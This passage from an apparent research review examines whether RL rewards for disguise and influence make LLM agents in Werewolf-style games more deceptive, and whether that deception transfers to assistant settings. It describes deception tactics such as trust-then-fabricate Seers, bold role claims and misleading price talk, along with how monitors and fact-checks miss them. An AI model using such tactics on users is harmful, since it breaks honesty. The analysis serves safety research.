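The hidden side also copied speeches, but from opponents, so this copying wasn't a way of leaving work to teammates. At the peak, 45% of its speeches nearly copied an opponent's, compared with 2% after imitation. In one game of Chameleon, the player who didn't know the secret word repeated another player's clue, "wool", and then joined in accusing an innocent player whose clue had been "south". Everyone voted for the innocent player. Treating repeated words as independent support is dangerous because an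 opponent can repeat them too.

Copying the Seer is probably a crude form of coordination that helps against these opponents but is easy to exploit. A Werewolf who claims to be the Seer before the real one speaks might get the villagers to repeat a false accusation. The village's improvement against Qwen suggests that its methods don't depend on Gemma, but Qwen had no training against villagers who copy.

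A direct test would be to replay these games with the later villagers' speeches removed or replaced by independent arguments, while everyone still hears the Seer. If the villagers then voted together less often, the repetition was helping them coordinate. If their votes stayed the same, the repeated speeches added nothing, and training reinforced them only because every turn in a winning game gets the same credit.

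## Do intermediate rewards make agents more deceptive?

If every turn in a won game gets the same credit, training also reinforces the lies that the agent told along the way. Agents can therefore learn to deceive from the outcome reward alone, and on the informed side they can hardly win without deception. Intermediate rewards could add to this in four ways, which don't always go together:

- The agent makes more false statements.
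- It tells bolder lies. A Werewolf who claims to be the Seer takes a bigger risk than one who claims to be a plain Villager, because the real Seer can object.
- Its deception becomes more effective, so it changes other players' beliefs or votes more often.
- The model becomes more deceptive outside the game, for example when it answers a customer's question.

A Werewolf can tell fewer lies and still do more damage if those lies are more convincing. Similarly, in He and colleagues' experiment, the hidden side learned to accuse innocent players more often while making fewer statements that it knew to be false.

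Two experiments used intermediate rewards that directly favour deception. Wu and colleagues rewarded the Thinker's Werewolves for disguising themselves, and Zhang and colleagues rewarded a Minion for steering other players' votes. Two other studies did not use reinforcement learning but offer ways to measure deception. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, changed an agent's goal through its prompt, and Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, gave agents written lessons from their earlier games.

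| Study | What changed the agents | False statements | Boldness | Effectiveness | Outside the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Outcome reward | Measured | Not measured | Wins | Measured |
| Wu and colleagues | Imitation, outcome and intermediate rewards | No overall count | Claims to be the Seer | Wins, people's impressions | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues, Minion test | Influence reward | Not measured | Not measured | Votes and wins | Not measured |
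| Fauchard and colleagues | New goal in the prompt | Not measured | Not measured | Votes and wins | Not measured |
| Mittal | Lessons in the prompt | Speakers' own labels | Types of deception | Suspicion and wins | Not measured |

The two experiments with intermediate rewards provide evidence about how bold and effective agents' lies become, but we can't tell from them whether such rewards make agents lie more often.

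### A reward for disguise

During the Thinker's training, the program adds up the probabilities that the good players give to a Werewolf having each role, and δ is the change in the sum for that role. The Werewolf earns 4δ when the good players become more likely to think it is the Seer, 2δ for the Witch, and δ for the Hunter or a Villager.

Suppose a Werewolf claims to be the Seer, and one good player's beliefs about it change as follows:

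| Possible role | Before | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seer | 0.1 | 0.5 | +1.6 |
| Witch | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Hunter or Villager | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Werewolf | 0.4 | 0.4 | none |

The Werewolf earns 1.1 points, although this player suspects it as much as before. If four players react this way, the Werewolf earns 4.4 points, more than half of the 8-point difference between a win and a loss. A quieter speech that lowers the suspicion from 0.4 to 0.3, and makes the listener think the speaker is a Villager instead, earns only 0.1 points per listener. The reward therefore strongly favours the bolder lie if it works.

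The Thinker's Werewolves nevertheless stopped using this bluff once they no longer imitated people, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the bluff's difficulty. The reward also helps to explain the change. If the listener in the example believes the real Seer instead, and now gives the Werewolf a 90% chance of being a Werewolf and a 10% chance of being a Hunter or Villager, the Werewolf loses 0.9 points. The bluff then earns more than the quieter speech only if it works more than half the time. An agent that is still bad at bluffing will succeed less often than that, so training makes the claim rarer before the agent can get better at it.

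In this case, reinforcement learning made the lies less bold, and the boldest lie came from human players. To keep that lie, Wu and colleagues lowered the imitation weight only from 0.1 to 0.01. They mention the effect while explaining their settings and don't report how often the Werewolves made the claim before or after. They also don't report a run without the disguise reward, which would show whether the Werewolves would have given up the bluff even sooner.

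The Thinker's rewards include 0.5 points for any player who claims a good role. A Werewolf who makes this claim is lying, and earns the points whether or not anybody believes it. This gives Werewolves a reason to make more false statements, or at least to repeat the same one, but Wu and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

The disguise reward also resembles potential-based shaping, because it is the change in a score. If the program counts every change, a Werewolf can't accumulate points by repeatedly raising and lowering the same belief. But none of the listed rewards returns the score to zero at the end of the game, so a Werewolf would keep the points for a good disguise even if its team lost.

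### Did the disguises work?

Before training an agent to lie well, researchers have to stop it from confessing. Wu and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game well to check speeches for obvious errors, such as a Werewolf openly saying that it is one. The share of Werewolf speeches without such errors was:

| Language model | Without the Thinker | With the Thinker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24.8% | 28.6% |
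| GPT-4 | 66.7% | 96.2% |

GPT-4 followed the Thinker's instructions and mostly stopped revealing its role, but GPT-3.5 often revealed its role even when instructed not to. The comparison is between agents with the whole Thinker and agents without it, so the improvement may come as much from imitating people as from any reward.

If the trained Werewolves deceive well, extra training may also be part of the reason, since the Werewolf model got five times as many training iterations as the village model. A run with the same 5:1 ratio but no disguise reward could separate the effect of the extra training from that of the reward.

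The disguises also seem to have worked better on other agents than on people. Werewolves that combined GPT-4 with the Thinker won 78.4% of their games in one mix of nine AI players, but 65.0% in 200 games with one human and eight AI players.

One human among nine players may not explain the whole difference. The all-AI mix also included GPT-4 without the Thinker, whose cautious voting helped the Werewolves, and the games with people left it out. Still, people's suspicion of Werewolves who voted together points to a weakness in the reward. The reward depends on the estimates of the good players' trained networks, so if those networks don't learn to detect such voting, it doesn't discourage Werewolves from voting together.

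### Paying a Minion to steer votes

Zhang and colleagues' Minion test rewards the effect of deception more directly. The trained agent plays the Minion in One Night Werewolf, so it knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf escapes. During the discussion, it chooses a player other than the Werewolf as its target. Its reward depends on whether the other players' final votes go to this target and not to the Werewolf.

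The researchers let the Minion choose its own target because a target assigned by the program might be implausible. If everyone already trusts player 3, for instance, even a good speaker may fail to get player 3 exiled.

The table shows the percentage-point change from the first 20 training steps to the last 20. Wolf protection is the share of the other players who don't vote for the Werewolf.

| Model | Votes for the target | Wolf protection | Werewolf team's wins |
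|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 |

All fifteen changes are positive, but most are small. Zhang and colleagues also ran the test four times with Qwen2.5-7B, and votes for the target rose by 16.5, 7.0, 26.3 and 10.9 points. The training fairly clearly works for that model, but its results varied by almost 20 points between runs, so the gains of 2 to 6 points for the bottom three models could be chance. DeepSeek-7B's lead is also uncertain, because Qwen's best run came close to it.

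More votes for the Minion's target don't always mean that the Minion was more persuasive. It may have learned to pick players whom the others already suspected, and the test can't rule this out because, unlike the same researchers' Avalon test, it has no vote before the discussion. Wolf protection is better evidence because it rises only if fewer players vote for the Werewolf. DeepSeek-7B's large gain there, together with its team's wins, suggests that its Minion changed the vote. But a vote for the Minion also counts as sparing the Werewolf, so the Minion might have protected its partner partly by looking suspicious itself.

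Message length alone doesn't explain the results, though longer messages may have helped some models. Qwen2.5-7B's messages became much longer, and did so in all four repeated runs. Qwen2.5-14B's messages also grew. DeepSeek-7B improved the most, with a more moderate increase in length, while the messages of GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-4B hardly changed in length.

Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether the messages were true. A Minion could falsely claim, "I was the Seer, and player 3 is a Werewolf." It could also truthfully point out that player 3 has changed their story, and if player 3 did so by mistake, the village still exiles an innocent player. Both messages earn the same reward, so the agents could have gained votes while telling more lies, fewer lies or the same number.

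### What changes when an agent has a different goal?

A model can also become more deceptive without any training. Fauchard and colleagues gave one player in an eight-player game of Werewolf a new goal in its prompt while everyone else played as usual. The player was either "individualistic" and cared only about staying alive, or "malevolent" and wanted the other team to win. They tested four models and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal.

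The individualistic goal resembles a survival reward with no reward for winning, so it gives some idea of what an extreme survival reward might encourage. These players mostly withheld information. Seers revealed their role in 20% of their utterances, compared with 36% when they had their normal goal. Doctors protected themselves far more often:

| Model | Normal goal | Staying alive |
|---|---|---|
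| Qwen 3.5 27B | 5.7% | 38.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.1% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6% | 33.3% |

This didn't significantly improve their survival. One such player on the village side lowered the village's win rate by 13.75 percentage points on average, but the difference was statistically significant in only a few of the individual settings.

Malevolent Seers did the most damage, lowering the village's win rate by as much as 57 points. In the reasoning Fauchard and colleagues read, these Seers first shared true results to gain trust, then relied on that trust when inventing evidence against innocent players. Such a Seer may tell only a few lies in a game, but its true statements make those lies more effective.

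The other players rarely noticed when a player's goal had changed. They didn't vote against that player much more than usual, and they mostly couldn't identify the player even when the researchers prompted them to consider whether someone was pursuing a different goal. When the researchers compared texts using an embedding model, the private reasoning formed separate groups for the three goals, while the public speeches largely overlapped.

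This comparison is limited evidence about deception. An agent whose prompt tells it to stay alive will probably mention staying alive in its reasoning, so its reasoning is easy to group. Embeddings also reflect subject and wording much more than truth. "I checked player 4, who is a Werewolf" has the same embedding whether the Seer is reporting a real result or making it up. The overlap shows that the agents kept talking in the usual way, but they may still have lied more.

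The results don't carry over directly to training either, because a prompted agent can read its new goal. An agent trained with a survival or influence reward may only learn habits that earned reward during training, and its private reasoning might never mention them. Someone reading that reasoning could then miss a change that was easy to see in Fauchard and colleagues' agents.

### Asking the speaker and the listeners

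To find out whether an agent lies more, Mittal collects ratings of each public statement. After the statement, Mittal uses a separate prompt to ask the speaker whether it was deceptive, how confident the speaker is in that answer, and what kind of deception it used, such as leaving something out, distorting facts, inventing them, changing the subject, or misrepresenting its role. Every other living player rates how suspicious the statement seemed, from 0 to 1.

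The program combines a listener's ratings of a player into a running score:

S_t = 0.7s_t + 0.3S_{t−1}.

Here s_t is the latest rating and S_{t−1} is the previous score. If a listener's score for a player was 0.2 and the next statement is rated 0.8, the new score is 0.62, so one bad statement can outweigh a good reputation.

Mittal used this method in a ten-player version of Werewolf with a Jester, who wins only if the others vote to exile it. Each of three models played 20 games in which it controlled every player. In half of them, the Jester's prompt included lessons the model had written after earlier games. Average suspicion scores were roughly 0.65 to 0.81 for Werewolves and Jesters, compared with 0.22 to 0.51 for Villagers and Doctors. A high score is bad for a Werewolf, whose disguise is failing, but good for a Jester, who wants to be exiled. Researchers therefore have to compare listeners'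 reactions with the speaker's goal.

The models also differed in how they labelled their deception. DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled about 62% of its Jester's statements as fabrication, while GPT-4.1 never used that label and more often chose the labels for distortion and role misrepresentation. These may be real differences in style, but the categories overlap. A Werewolf who says "I'm a Villager" is both inventing a fact and misrepresenting its role, so two models could label the same lie differently.

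DeepSeek's Jester won seven out of ten games with lessons from earlier games and three out of ten without them, while the share of fabrication stayed about the same. An agent might therefore deceive more effectively without changing the kind of lies it tells, but ten games per setting are too few to be sure that it improved at all.

Researchers could use the same ratings to compare an agent trained with a disguise or influence reward to one trained only on wins. They shouldn't rely on the speaker's labels alone, because a model that has learned to conceal things during training could start labelling its lies as honest. The program can check many statements, since it has a record of each player's role and everything the player has seen. Researchers could then use the listeners' ratings to see which false statements the other players believed.

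### Does deception learned in the game carry over?

The rules of Werewolf allow lying. All the players know that some of them have to lie, and a Villager who pretends to be the Seer to protect the real one is playing well. On this view, a reward for disguise is no more worrying than a reward for bluffing in poker, and an agent that never lied would play badly.

That is a good answer to the objection that the agent is misbehaving during the game, but it doesn't address the worry that deception may transfer to other settings. Reinforcement learning changes what a model tends to do, and nothing guarantees that the change applies only in Werewolf. Unlike a Werewolf player, someone who asks an assistant about a product hasn't agreed to be deceived.

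How serious this is depends partly on which part of the agent learned. The Thinker reads and writes tables of claims about nine players, so it can't mislead anyone in an ordinary conversation. The disguise reward doesn't change the language model that puts the Thinker's claims into words. In Zhang and colleagues' Minion test, by contrast, training changed the language model's weights, which would also produce its answers to other questions.

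He and colleagues directly tested whether behavior learned in the games transfers to conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. With longer training in the games, the model replaced some of its outright falsehoods with evasions and half-truths. It seems to have carried over a way of deceiving, but it did not become clearly more or less honest overall.

Their agents trained almost entirely on the game's result, though. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their agents outside the games, so their experiments don't show whether a disguise or influence reward makes transfer more likely. An influence reward could, because it credits the misleading message itself, while an outcome reward spreads the credit over everything the agent said. But the reward for the village side favours messages that lead others towards a real Werewolf, so training a model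 only as a villager might have quite a different effect from training it only as a Minion.

An agent's ability to deceive may also transfer separately from its tendency to deceive. In He and colleagues' experiment, the hidden side became much better at beating Gemma but did not improve against Qwen. The Thinker's Werewolves also had more trouble with people than with other agents. An agent like this might not fool anyone new but could still try to, and even a clumsy attempt to hide a product fault is a problem.

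To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same games for the same number of updates. All three would get the outcome reward, but the second would also get an influence reward as a Minion, and the third would also get one as a villager. Researchers could then use He and colleagues' conversations to test whether the copies differ in how often they lie or evade questions. Each version would need several runs because Qwen2.5-7B's results varied so much in the Minion test.

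### Limits on influence rewards

Zhang and colleagues regard influence as a skill that people could misuse. They suggest that systems used outside games may need limits based on truthfulness, consent, users' autonomy and openness about uncertainty. They also argue that a reward should depend on whether the agent understands the situation correctly, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves an appropriate goal. An agent rewarded only for the effect could become good at persuading people of things that are wrong. The paper doesn't test these proposals.

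The simplest truthfulness limit subtracts points for false statements. Suppose a lie earns the agent 0.3 points more than an honest message, and the program catches 60% of lies. For lying to earn less than honesty on average, the penalty must be larger than 0.5 points, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, report that a penalty for verified deception made agents less deceptive in tasks such as online shopping while preserving their performance.

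A penalty for every false statement would make the informed side in Werewolf almost unplayable. A designer could exempt lies about one's own role and penalise only invented evidence, but even a perfect check for invented evidence would miss unfair accusations, which are harder to disprove. In the study by He and colleagues, the hidden side already moved from false claims to unfair accusations, and a penalty for false claims would push agents further in that direction.

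Some penalties on speech work against honesty. Zhang and colleagues' combined reward for full games takes points from a player who publicly reveals its team's private information, so a Werewolf loses points for truthfully naming its partner. This makes sense as training for the game, but most people would want an assistant that knows about a fault to disclose it.

Wu and colleagues suggest instead controlling the agent's speech after training. Their system already compares each speech with the Thinker's instructions. They propose also checking for harmful speech or deception that goes beyond the game, and replacing any such speech with a standard response. They would also log the agent's beliefs about the other players and its instructions for each speech, so that people can trace a lie back to its source. This is practical for the Thinker, which produces both as separate outputs. A language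 model that writes its speeches directly has no separate instructions to log, and its written reasoning may leave out why it chose a particular lie.

A designer could also measure whether listeners end up with more accurate beliefs. The speaking reward in Sarkar and colleagues' Among Us experiment does this for crewmates, and it would penalise true but misleading remarks that a fact check would miss. It can't replace the fact check, because crewmates in that experiment earned the reward even when they invented evidence against the real imposter. A designer who wants agents to influence others honestly would need both, but outside a game there is often no record of the truth to check against.

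## Do agents trained on intermediate rewards win more games?

Zhang and colleagues trained whole teams in six-player Werewolf, nine-player Werewolf and Avalon. They based rewards on beliefs, influence and game events, and gave none for winning. Win rates rose a great deal, although it is less clear which part of the training caused the rise.

### The joint reward

After each game, the program calculates

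R = λ_read R_read + λ_inf R_inf + λ_aux R_aux − λ_fmt P_fmt − λ_leak P_leak.

R_read is the belief reward, and R_inf is the influence reward. R_aux rewards useful events, such as exiling a Werewolf, protecting a teammate or choosing a good quest team. P_fmt penalizes answers the program can't read, and P_leak penalizes illegally revealing secrets in public. Each λ is a weight, but the paper doesn't give the values.

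With this kind of reward, a team can score more for a loss than for a win. Suppose the first three weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and R_aux is the share of Werewolves the village has exiled. A village with a belief score of 0.7 and an influence score of 0.6 exiles one of two Werewolves and then loses, for a reward of 0.28 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.62. Another village scores 0.4 on both beliefs and influence but exiles both Werewolves and wins, for a reward of 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.52. A rising reward therefore doesn't guarantee more wins, so it is useful to check the win rate separately.

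In all three games, it rose along with the reward:

| | Six-player Werewolf | Nine-player Werewolf | Avalon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.25 to nearly 1.0 | 0.10 to 0.95 or more | near 0 to 0.65–0.75 |
| Total reward | 0.15 to 0.57 | 0.10 to above 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.55 |
| Belief score | 0.05 to 0.70 | rose, then became less steady | rose to 0.85–0.90 |
| Influence score | 0.10 to above 0.60 | rose to about 0.70 | rose to nearly 1.0 |

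Changes this large are very unlikely to be due to luck. But the win rate isn't fully independent of the reward, because the village wins by exiling every Werewolf, so rewarding exiles is close to rewarding wins. Without knowing how the rewards were weighted, we can't tell how much the agents learned from the rewards for exiles and how much from those for beliefs and influence.

Some of the improvement may also come from learning the answer format. In a six-player game with two Werewolves, a villager who names two of the other five players at random gets an average belief score of 0.4. With one Werewolf, naming one player at random averages 0.2. The model started at only 0.05, so it probably often gave no readable answer. If its votes were also unreadable at first, learning to cast valid votes would have won it some games.

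The influence score is also hard to interpret, because it rises when other players respond as the agent intended, and on a trained team many of those players are copies of the same model. These copies could learn to follow each other without getting better at persuading players that aren't copies.

In Avalon, the belief and influence scores ended higher than in Werewolf, but the win rate ended lower. The Assassin's guess at Merlin's identity could explain the lower win rate if the trained model played the good side, which the paper doesn't specify. In a five-player game, a blind guess is right a third of the time, so a good team that always completed three quests would still win only 67% of its games. None of the events the paper lists for R_aux involves keeping Merlin hidden, although the penalty for revealing secrets may help with this.

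### Why persuasion can hurt

The joint reward requires agents to state their beliefs and what they want each message to achieve. Stating these could help agents even without training, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect using prompts alone. Untrained models played the village side in Werewolf with a record of their suspicions, a plan for influencing others, both, or neither. The rules and opponents stayed the same.

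| Model | Neither | Belief record | Influence plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |
| Average | 18.6% | 23.4% | 19.9% | 27.0% |

All five models did best with both aids, and only Qwen3-4B did worse with the influence plan alone than with neither. The paper doesn't give the number of games, so this drop could be due to chance. Qwen3-4B scored 12% with the plan alone and 34% with both aids, a much larger gap that is less likely to be due to chance.

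Persuasion can hurt because it replaces several players' judgments with one. Suppose five villagers must choose which of two suspects is a Werewolf, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote finds the Werewolf 68% of the time. If one villager persuades the other four, the village is right only as often as that villager, which is 60% of the time. The village's chance would drop to 40% if the persuasive villager were right 40% of the time, and rise to 80% if that villager were right 80% of the time.

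Writing down beliefs may not help an agent if those beliefs are too inaccurate. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) found that villagers who estimated everyone's roles did worse than villagers who only adapted their strategy. The paper suggests that poor estimates caused this, since the estimates' accuracy for Werewolves was only about 0.30. With 30 games per setting, the difference could also be due to chance.

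A larger test supports the use of explicit beliefs. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) compared 200 games in which the agents' prompts contained beliefs about the other players with 200 games in which they didn't, using the same random seeds. Adding beliefs raised the good side's win rate from 20.5% to 39%. It turned 58 losses into wins and 21 wins into losses, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

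Neither this prompt test nor the one by Zhang and colleagues changed the models' weights, so part of the jointly trained agents' success may come from the instruction to write down beliefs and aims. But even with both aids, the best untrained model won only 37% of its games, far below the win rates after training.

### New opponents

A village that wins nearly every game against its training opponents may only have learned their weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the trained nine-player village against nine different models playing the Werewolves, with 100 valid games for each:

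| Werewolf model | Village wins | Belief score | Others followed | Werewolves exiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 91% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 94% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 85% |
| Qwen-Plus | 91% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 78% |
| GLM-4-9B | 90% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 81% |
| Qwen-Max | 90% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 0.58 | 0.71 | 79% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 87% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 79% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 81% | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% |
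| Kimi-K2.5 | 72% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 62% |

This is much stronger evidence than the training curves. Even against Kimi-K2.5, the village's true win rate is probably above 60%. The paper gives no results for the untrained village against these opponents, so we don't know how much the village improved against each. But the village won only about 10% of its games at the start of training, so the improvement is probably large.

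The village won most often against the Werewolves it could identify most accurately. Across the nine opponents, its win rate had a correlation of about 0.91 with its belief score and 0.49 with how often others followed its messages. This fits the idea that good beliefs matter more than influence alone, but nine opponents is a small sample, and a model that lies badly may also make other mistakes.

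The test replaced the Werewolves but not the villagers, so it doesn't show whether the agents can work with unfamiliar teammates. A trained villager always had trained teammates, who might share its habits. Replacing some of them with other models would test this. None of the opponents were human, and they couldn't learn from game to game, whereas regular opponents might find a way to exploit the village's habits.

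### Did the games look better to raters?

Zhang and colleagues also collected blinded ratings of complete nine-player games. The raters saw everyone's roles, the public discussion, all the actions and the villagers' private reasoning, but didn't know whether the village was trained. They scored each game from 1 to 5 and were told not to give a high score just because the village won.

| | Untrained | Trained |
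|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

The trained agents played better, but their average scores were still below the middle of the scale. The increase in human-likeness was small and not statistically significant. The agents still repeated accusations, changed their suspicions abruptly and wrote mechanical messages.

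The researchers also compared 74 pairs of games, each with one trained and one untrained village under the same conditions. The trained village scored higher overall in 42 pairs, the same in 25 and lower in 7. Only games with at least 99% readable answers from both sides qualified, so better formatting can't explain much of this difference.

The paper doesn't make clear how many of the raters were human. It describes all 178 ratings as coming from invited human participants, but it also mentions a "scalable evaluator" that overlaps with Qwen3.7-Plus, a language model used as one of the opponents, so a model probably provided some of the ratings. If it rated each game in the 74 pairs once, it provided 148 ratings and people provided only 30.

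The researchers repeated the comparison without the games against Qwen3.7-Plus. The overall improvement was again 1.09 points, so bias towards or against that opponent doesn't explain it. But this doesn't show that people would agree with the model's ratings. Separate results for the human ratings would show whether they do.

### Why the two training experiments aren't comparable

It is tempting to conclude that intermediate rewards succeeded where the outcome reward failed. In the same researchers' outcome-only experiment, the win rate ended below 40% in both Werewolf and Avalon. But the two experiments differed in more than the reward:

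| | Outcome-only training | Joint-reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Winning | Beliefs, influence and events, minus penalties |
| Trained players | One | Everyone on one side |
| Roles | Both sides, changing between games | One side |
| Teammates | Fixed models | Copies of the trained model |
| Training examples per game | From one player | From every player on the side |
| Stated beliefs and aims | Not mentioned | Required for the reward |

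The number of trained players alone could make a large difference. If each trained villager raised the village's chance of winning by 12 percentage points, training four would raise it by 48. Training the whole team also provides more training examples and lets its members learn to coordinate.

Changing roles also makes learning harder, because an agent that is sometimes a Werewolf and sometimes a villager has to learn two nearly opposite ways of playing from the same number of games.

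Outcome rewards can work when the model first learns by imitation. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the team won about 80% of its training games after training on all its seats, with no reward for beliefs or influence. So the failure of Zhang and colleagues' outcome-only runs doesn't show that the joint reward was necessary.

Zhang and colleagues say they left the win out of the joint reward because it gave a sparse and unstable signal in preliminary runs. If those runs trained a whole side, they could provide much of the missing comparison. But the paper doesn't report the runs' settings or win rates, so we can't tell how badly they went or whether more training would have helped.

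Both experiments used fixed opponents, which makes a win rate near 100% easier to reach but can't explain the difference between the two results. In Among Us, where imposters and crewmates trained against each other's earlier versions, the crewmates won only a little more than half their games.

That Among Us study also has the clearest comparison of rewards in a hidden-role game, because Sarkar and colleagues compared versions that differed only in their training signals. Most of the gain came from the listening loss, not the speaking reward. The ranking of the versions mostly held when the researchers changed the rooms, tasks or number of players.

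### Sparse and shaped rewards in GameTalk

A second controlled comparison comes from games without hidden roles. *GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to talk with an opponent before playing rock-paper-scissors. The trained agent couldn't play paper, and its opponent, a fixed copy of the same model, didn't know this. The agent got 2 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

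The researchers used GRPO to assign credit more precisely to a single message. At a chosen turn, the program splits the conversation into eight branches. The agent replies separately in each branch, and all eight games continue to the end. GRPO then compares the results and updates the agent using only the replies at the split. Since the branches share everything that came before, earlier luck can't affect the comparison.

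They compared the game's own reward with two additions. The first rewards the agent for accurately predicting the opponent's next move. The second, an influence reward, takes the opponent model's probability of playing each move and calculates the best average score anyone could get against those probabilities. If the opponent would play paper with probability 0.5, rock with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, the best reply is scissors, which scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2 on average. If the agent's message raises the probability of paper to 0.8 and lowers the other two to 0.1 each, the best reply scores 1.7.

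| Training | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| Game reward only | 42% | 27% | 31% |
| Game reward and prediction | 21% | 35% | 43% |
| Game reward and influence | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Game reward, influence and natural speech | 57% | 26% | 17% |

The agent trained with the influence reward won more games than an untrained model, though its predictions were less accurate. The prediction reward improved the agent's predictions but made it worse at winning, since knowing what an opponent is likely to do doesn't help an agent that fails to act on it. These results don't mean that belief rewards are useless in Werewolf, where villagers need to know whom to accuse before influence can help them.

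Another experiment in the same paper makes the advantage of the influence reward less certain. Training includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. When Conchello Vendrell and colleagues reduced this penalty to a hundredth of its usual strength, the agent with only the game reward won 58% of its games. It always played scissors, which worked because the opponent played paper 58% of the time. The agent with the influence reward still lost fewer games, but reducing the penalty had raised the win rate as much as adding the influence reward.

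An agent that always plays the same way is easy to exploit once an opponent notices. The influence reward can also teach agents tricks that work on only one model, and the researchers tested their agents only against the fixed opponent. They report no repeated runs, so we don't know how much the results vary by chance.

Their main experiment compared GRPO with two other training methods in three games. One of these methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. GRPO raised the win rate from 31% to 73% in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. DPO did best in the other two games, a price competition and a bargaining game. But every trained agent received the influence reward, so this experiment can't show how much shaping contributed.

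In the price competition, the DPO agent learned to argue for high prices while undercutting its opponent. In one round it called $135 "a fair price" but charged $117. There was no version trained only on profit, so we can't tell whether the influence reward encouraged this or the agent would have learned it anyway.

### How to isolate the effect of shaping

The most useful experiment would train several versions of one model on the same Werewolf games, each with different rewards. All versions would start from the same weights, write down the same kinds of beliefs and aims, and lose points for unreadable answers. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) also keeps a check for valid answers in its outcome-only version, so that the versions differ only in the other rewards.

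| Version | Trained players | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One villager | Winning |
| 2 | One villager | Joint reward |
| 3 | Whole village | Winning |
| 4 | Whole village | Joint reward |
| 5 | Whole village | Game events only |
| 6 | Whole village | Winning, beliefs and influence |
| 7 | Whole village | Winning, with shuffled belief and influence scores |

Comparing versions 3 and 4 would show the effect of the reward for a whole team, and comparing versions 1 and 2 would show its effect for one player. Version 5 would test whether points for exiles are enough without points for beliefs or influence. In version 7, the program would randomly exchange the belief and influence scores between games in a group, so the scores would vary as much as in version 6 but would no longer be related to the games they were assigned to.

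A control like version 7 matters because an added reward also changes how GRPO scales its updates. If an agent loses every game in a group, the games all have the same outcome reward, so any difference comes from the added reward. Suppose a group contains two lost games, with belief scores of 0.50 and 0.52. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1 and +1, as large as those for a loss and a win.

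*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that an added reward can sharply reduce performance outside hidden-role games. In two runs, agents without an added reward solved 42.9% and 40.7% of their test tasks, while agents rewarded for predictions solved 0.7% and 0%. When the researchers subtracted the group average but did not divide by the standard deviation, agents with the prediction reward solved 52.9%, compared with 57.9% for agents trained the same way without it.

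The researchers should also report each part of the reward separately. In *AVCORP* (2026), which used GRPO to train a model to identify good and evil players, four of the five original rewards saturated during training. With GRPO, a reward that is the same for every answer adds to the total score but has no effect on what the model learns.

Each version would need several training runs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their belief training, the improvement varied between runs with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. If win rates varied as much, four runs per version would reliably detect only differences well above 13 points. Ten runs would lower that 13-point threshold to about 8. The tests should use new deals, unfamiliar opponents and some unfamiliar teammates, and researchers should decide before training starts when to test the agents.

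Researchers should also measure the win rate at several points in training, because shaping may speed up learning without improving the final level of play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents trained with and without shaping in a strategy game, with four runs for each reward. After 24 hours, the agents with shaping led by 150 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 70% of games against the others. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63%, and the best agent without shaping was ahead of two of the four with it. The final agent, which trained for much longer on wins and losses alone, reached superhuman play. If Werewolf agents followed the same pattern, the joint reward would mainly save training time.
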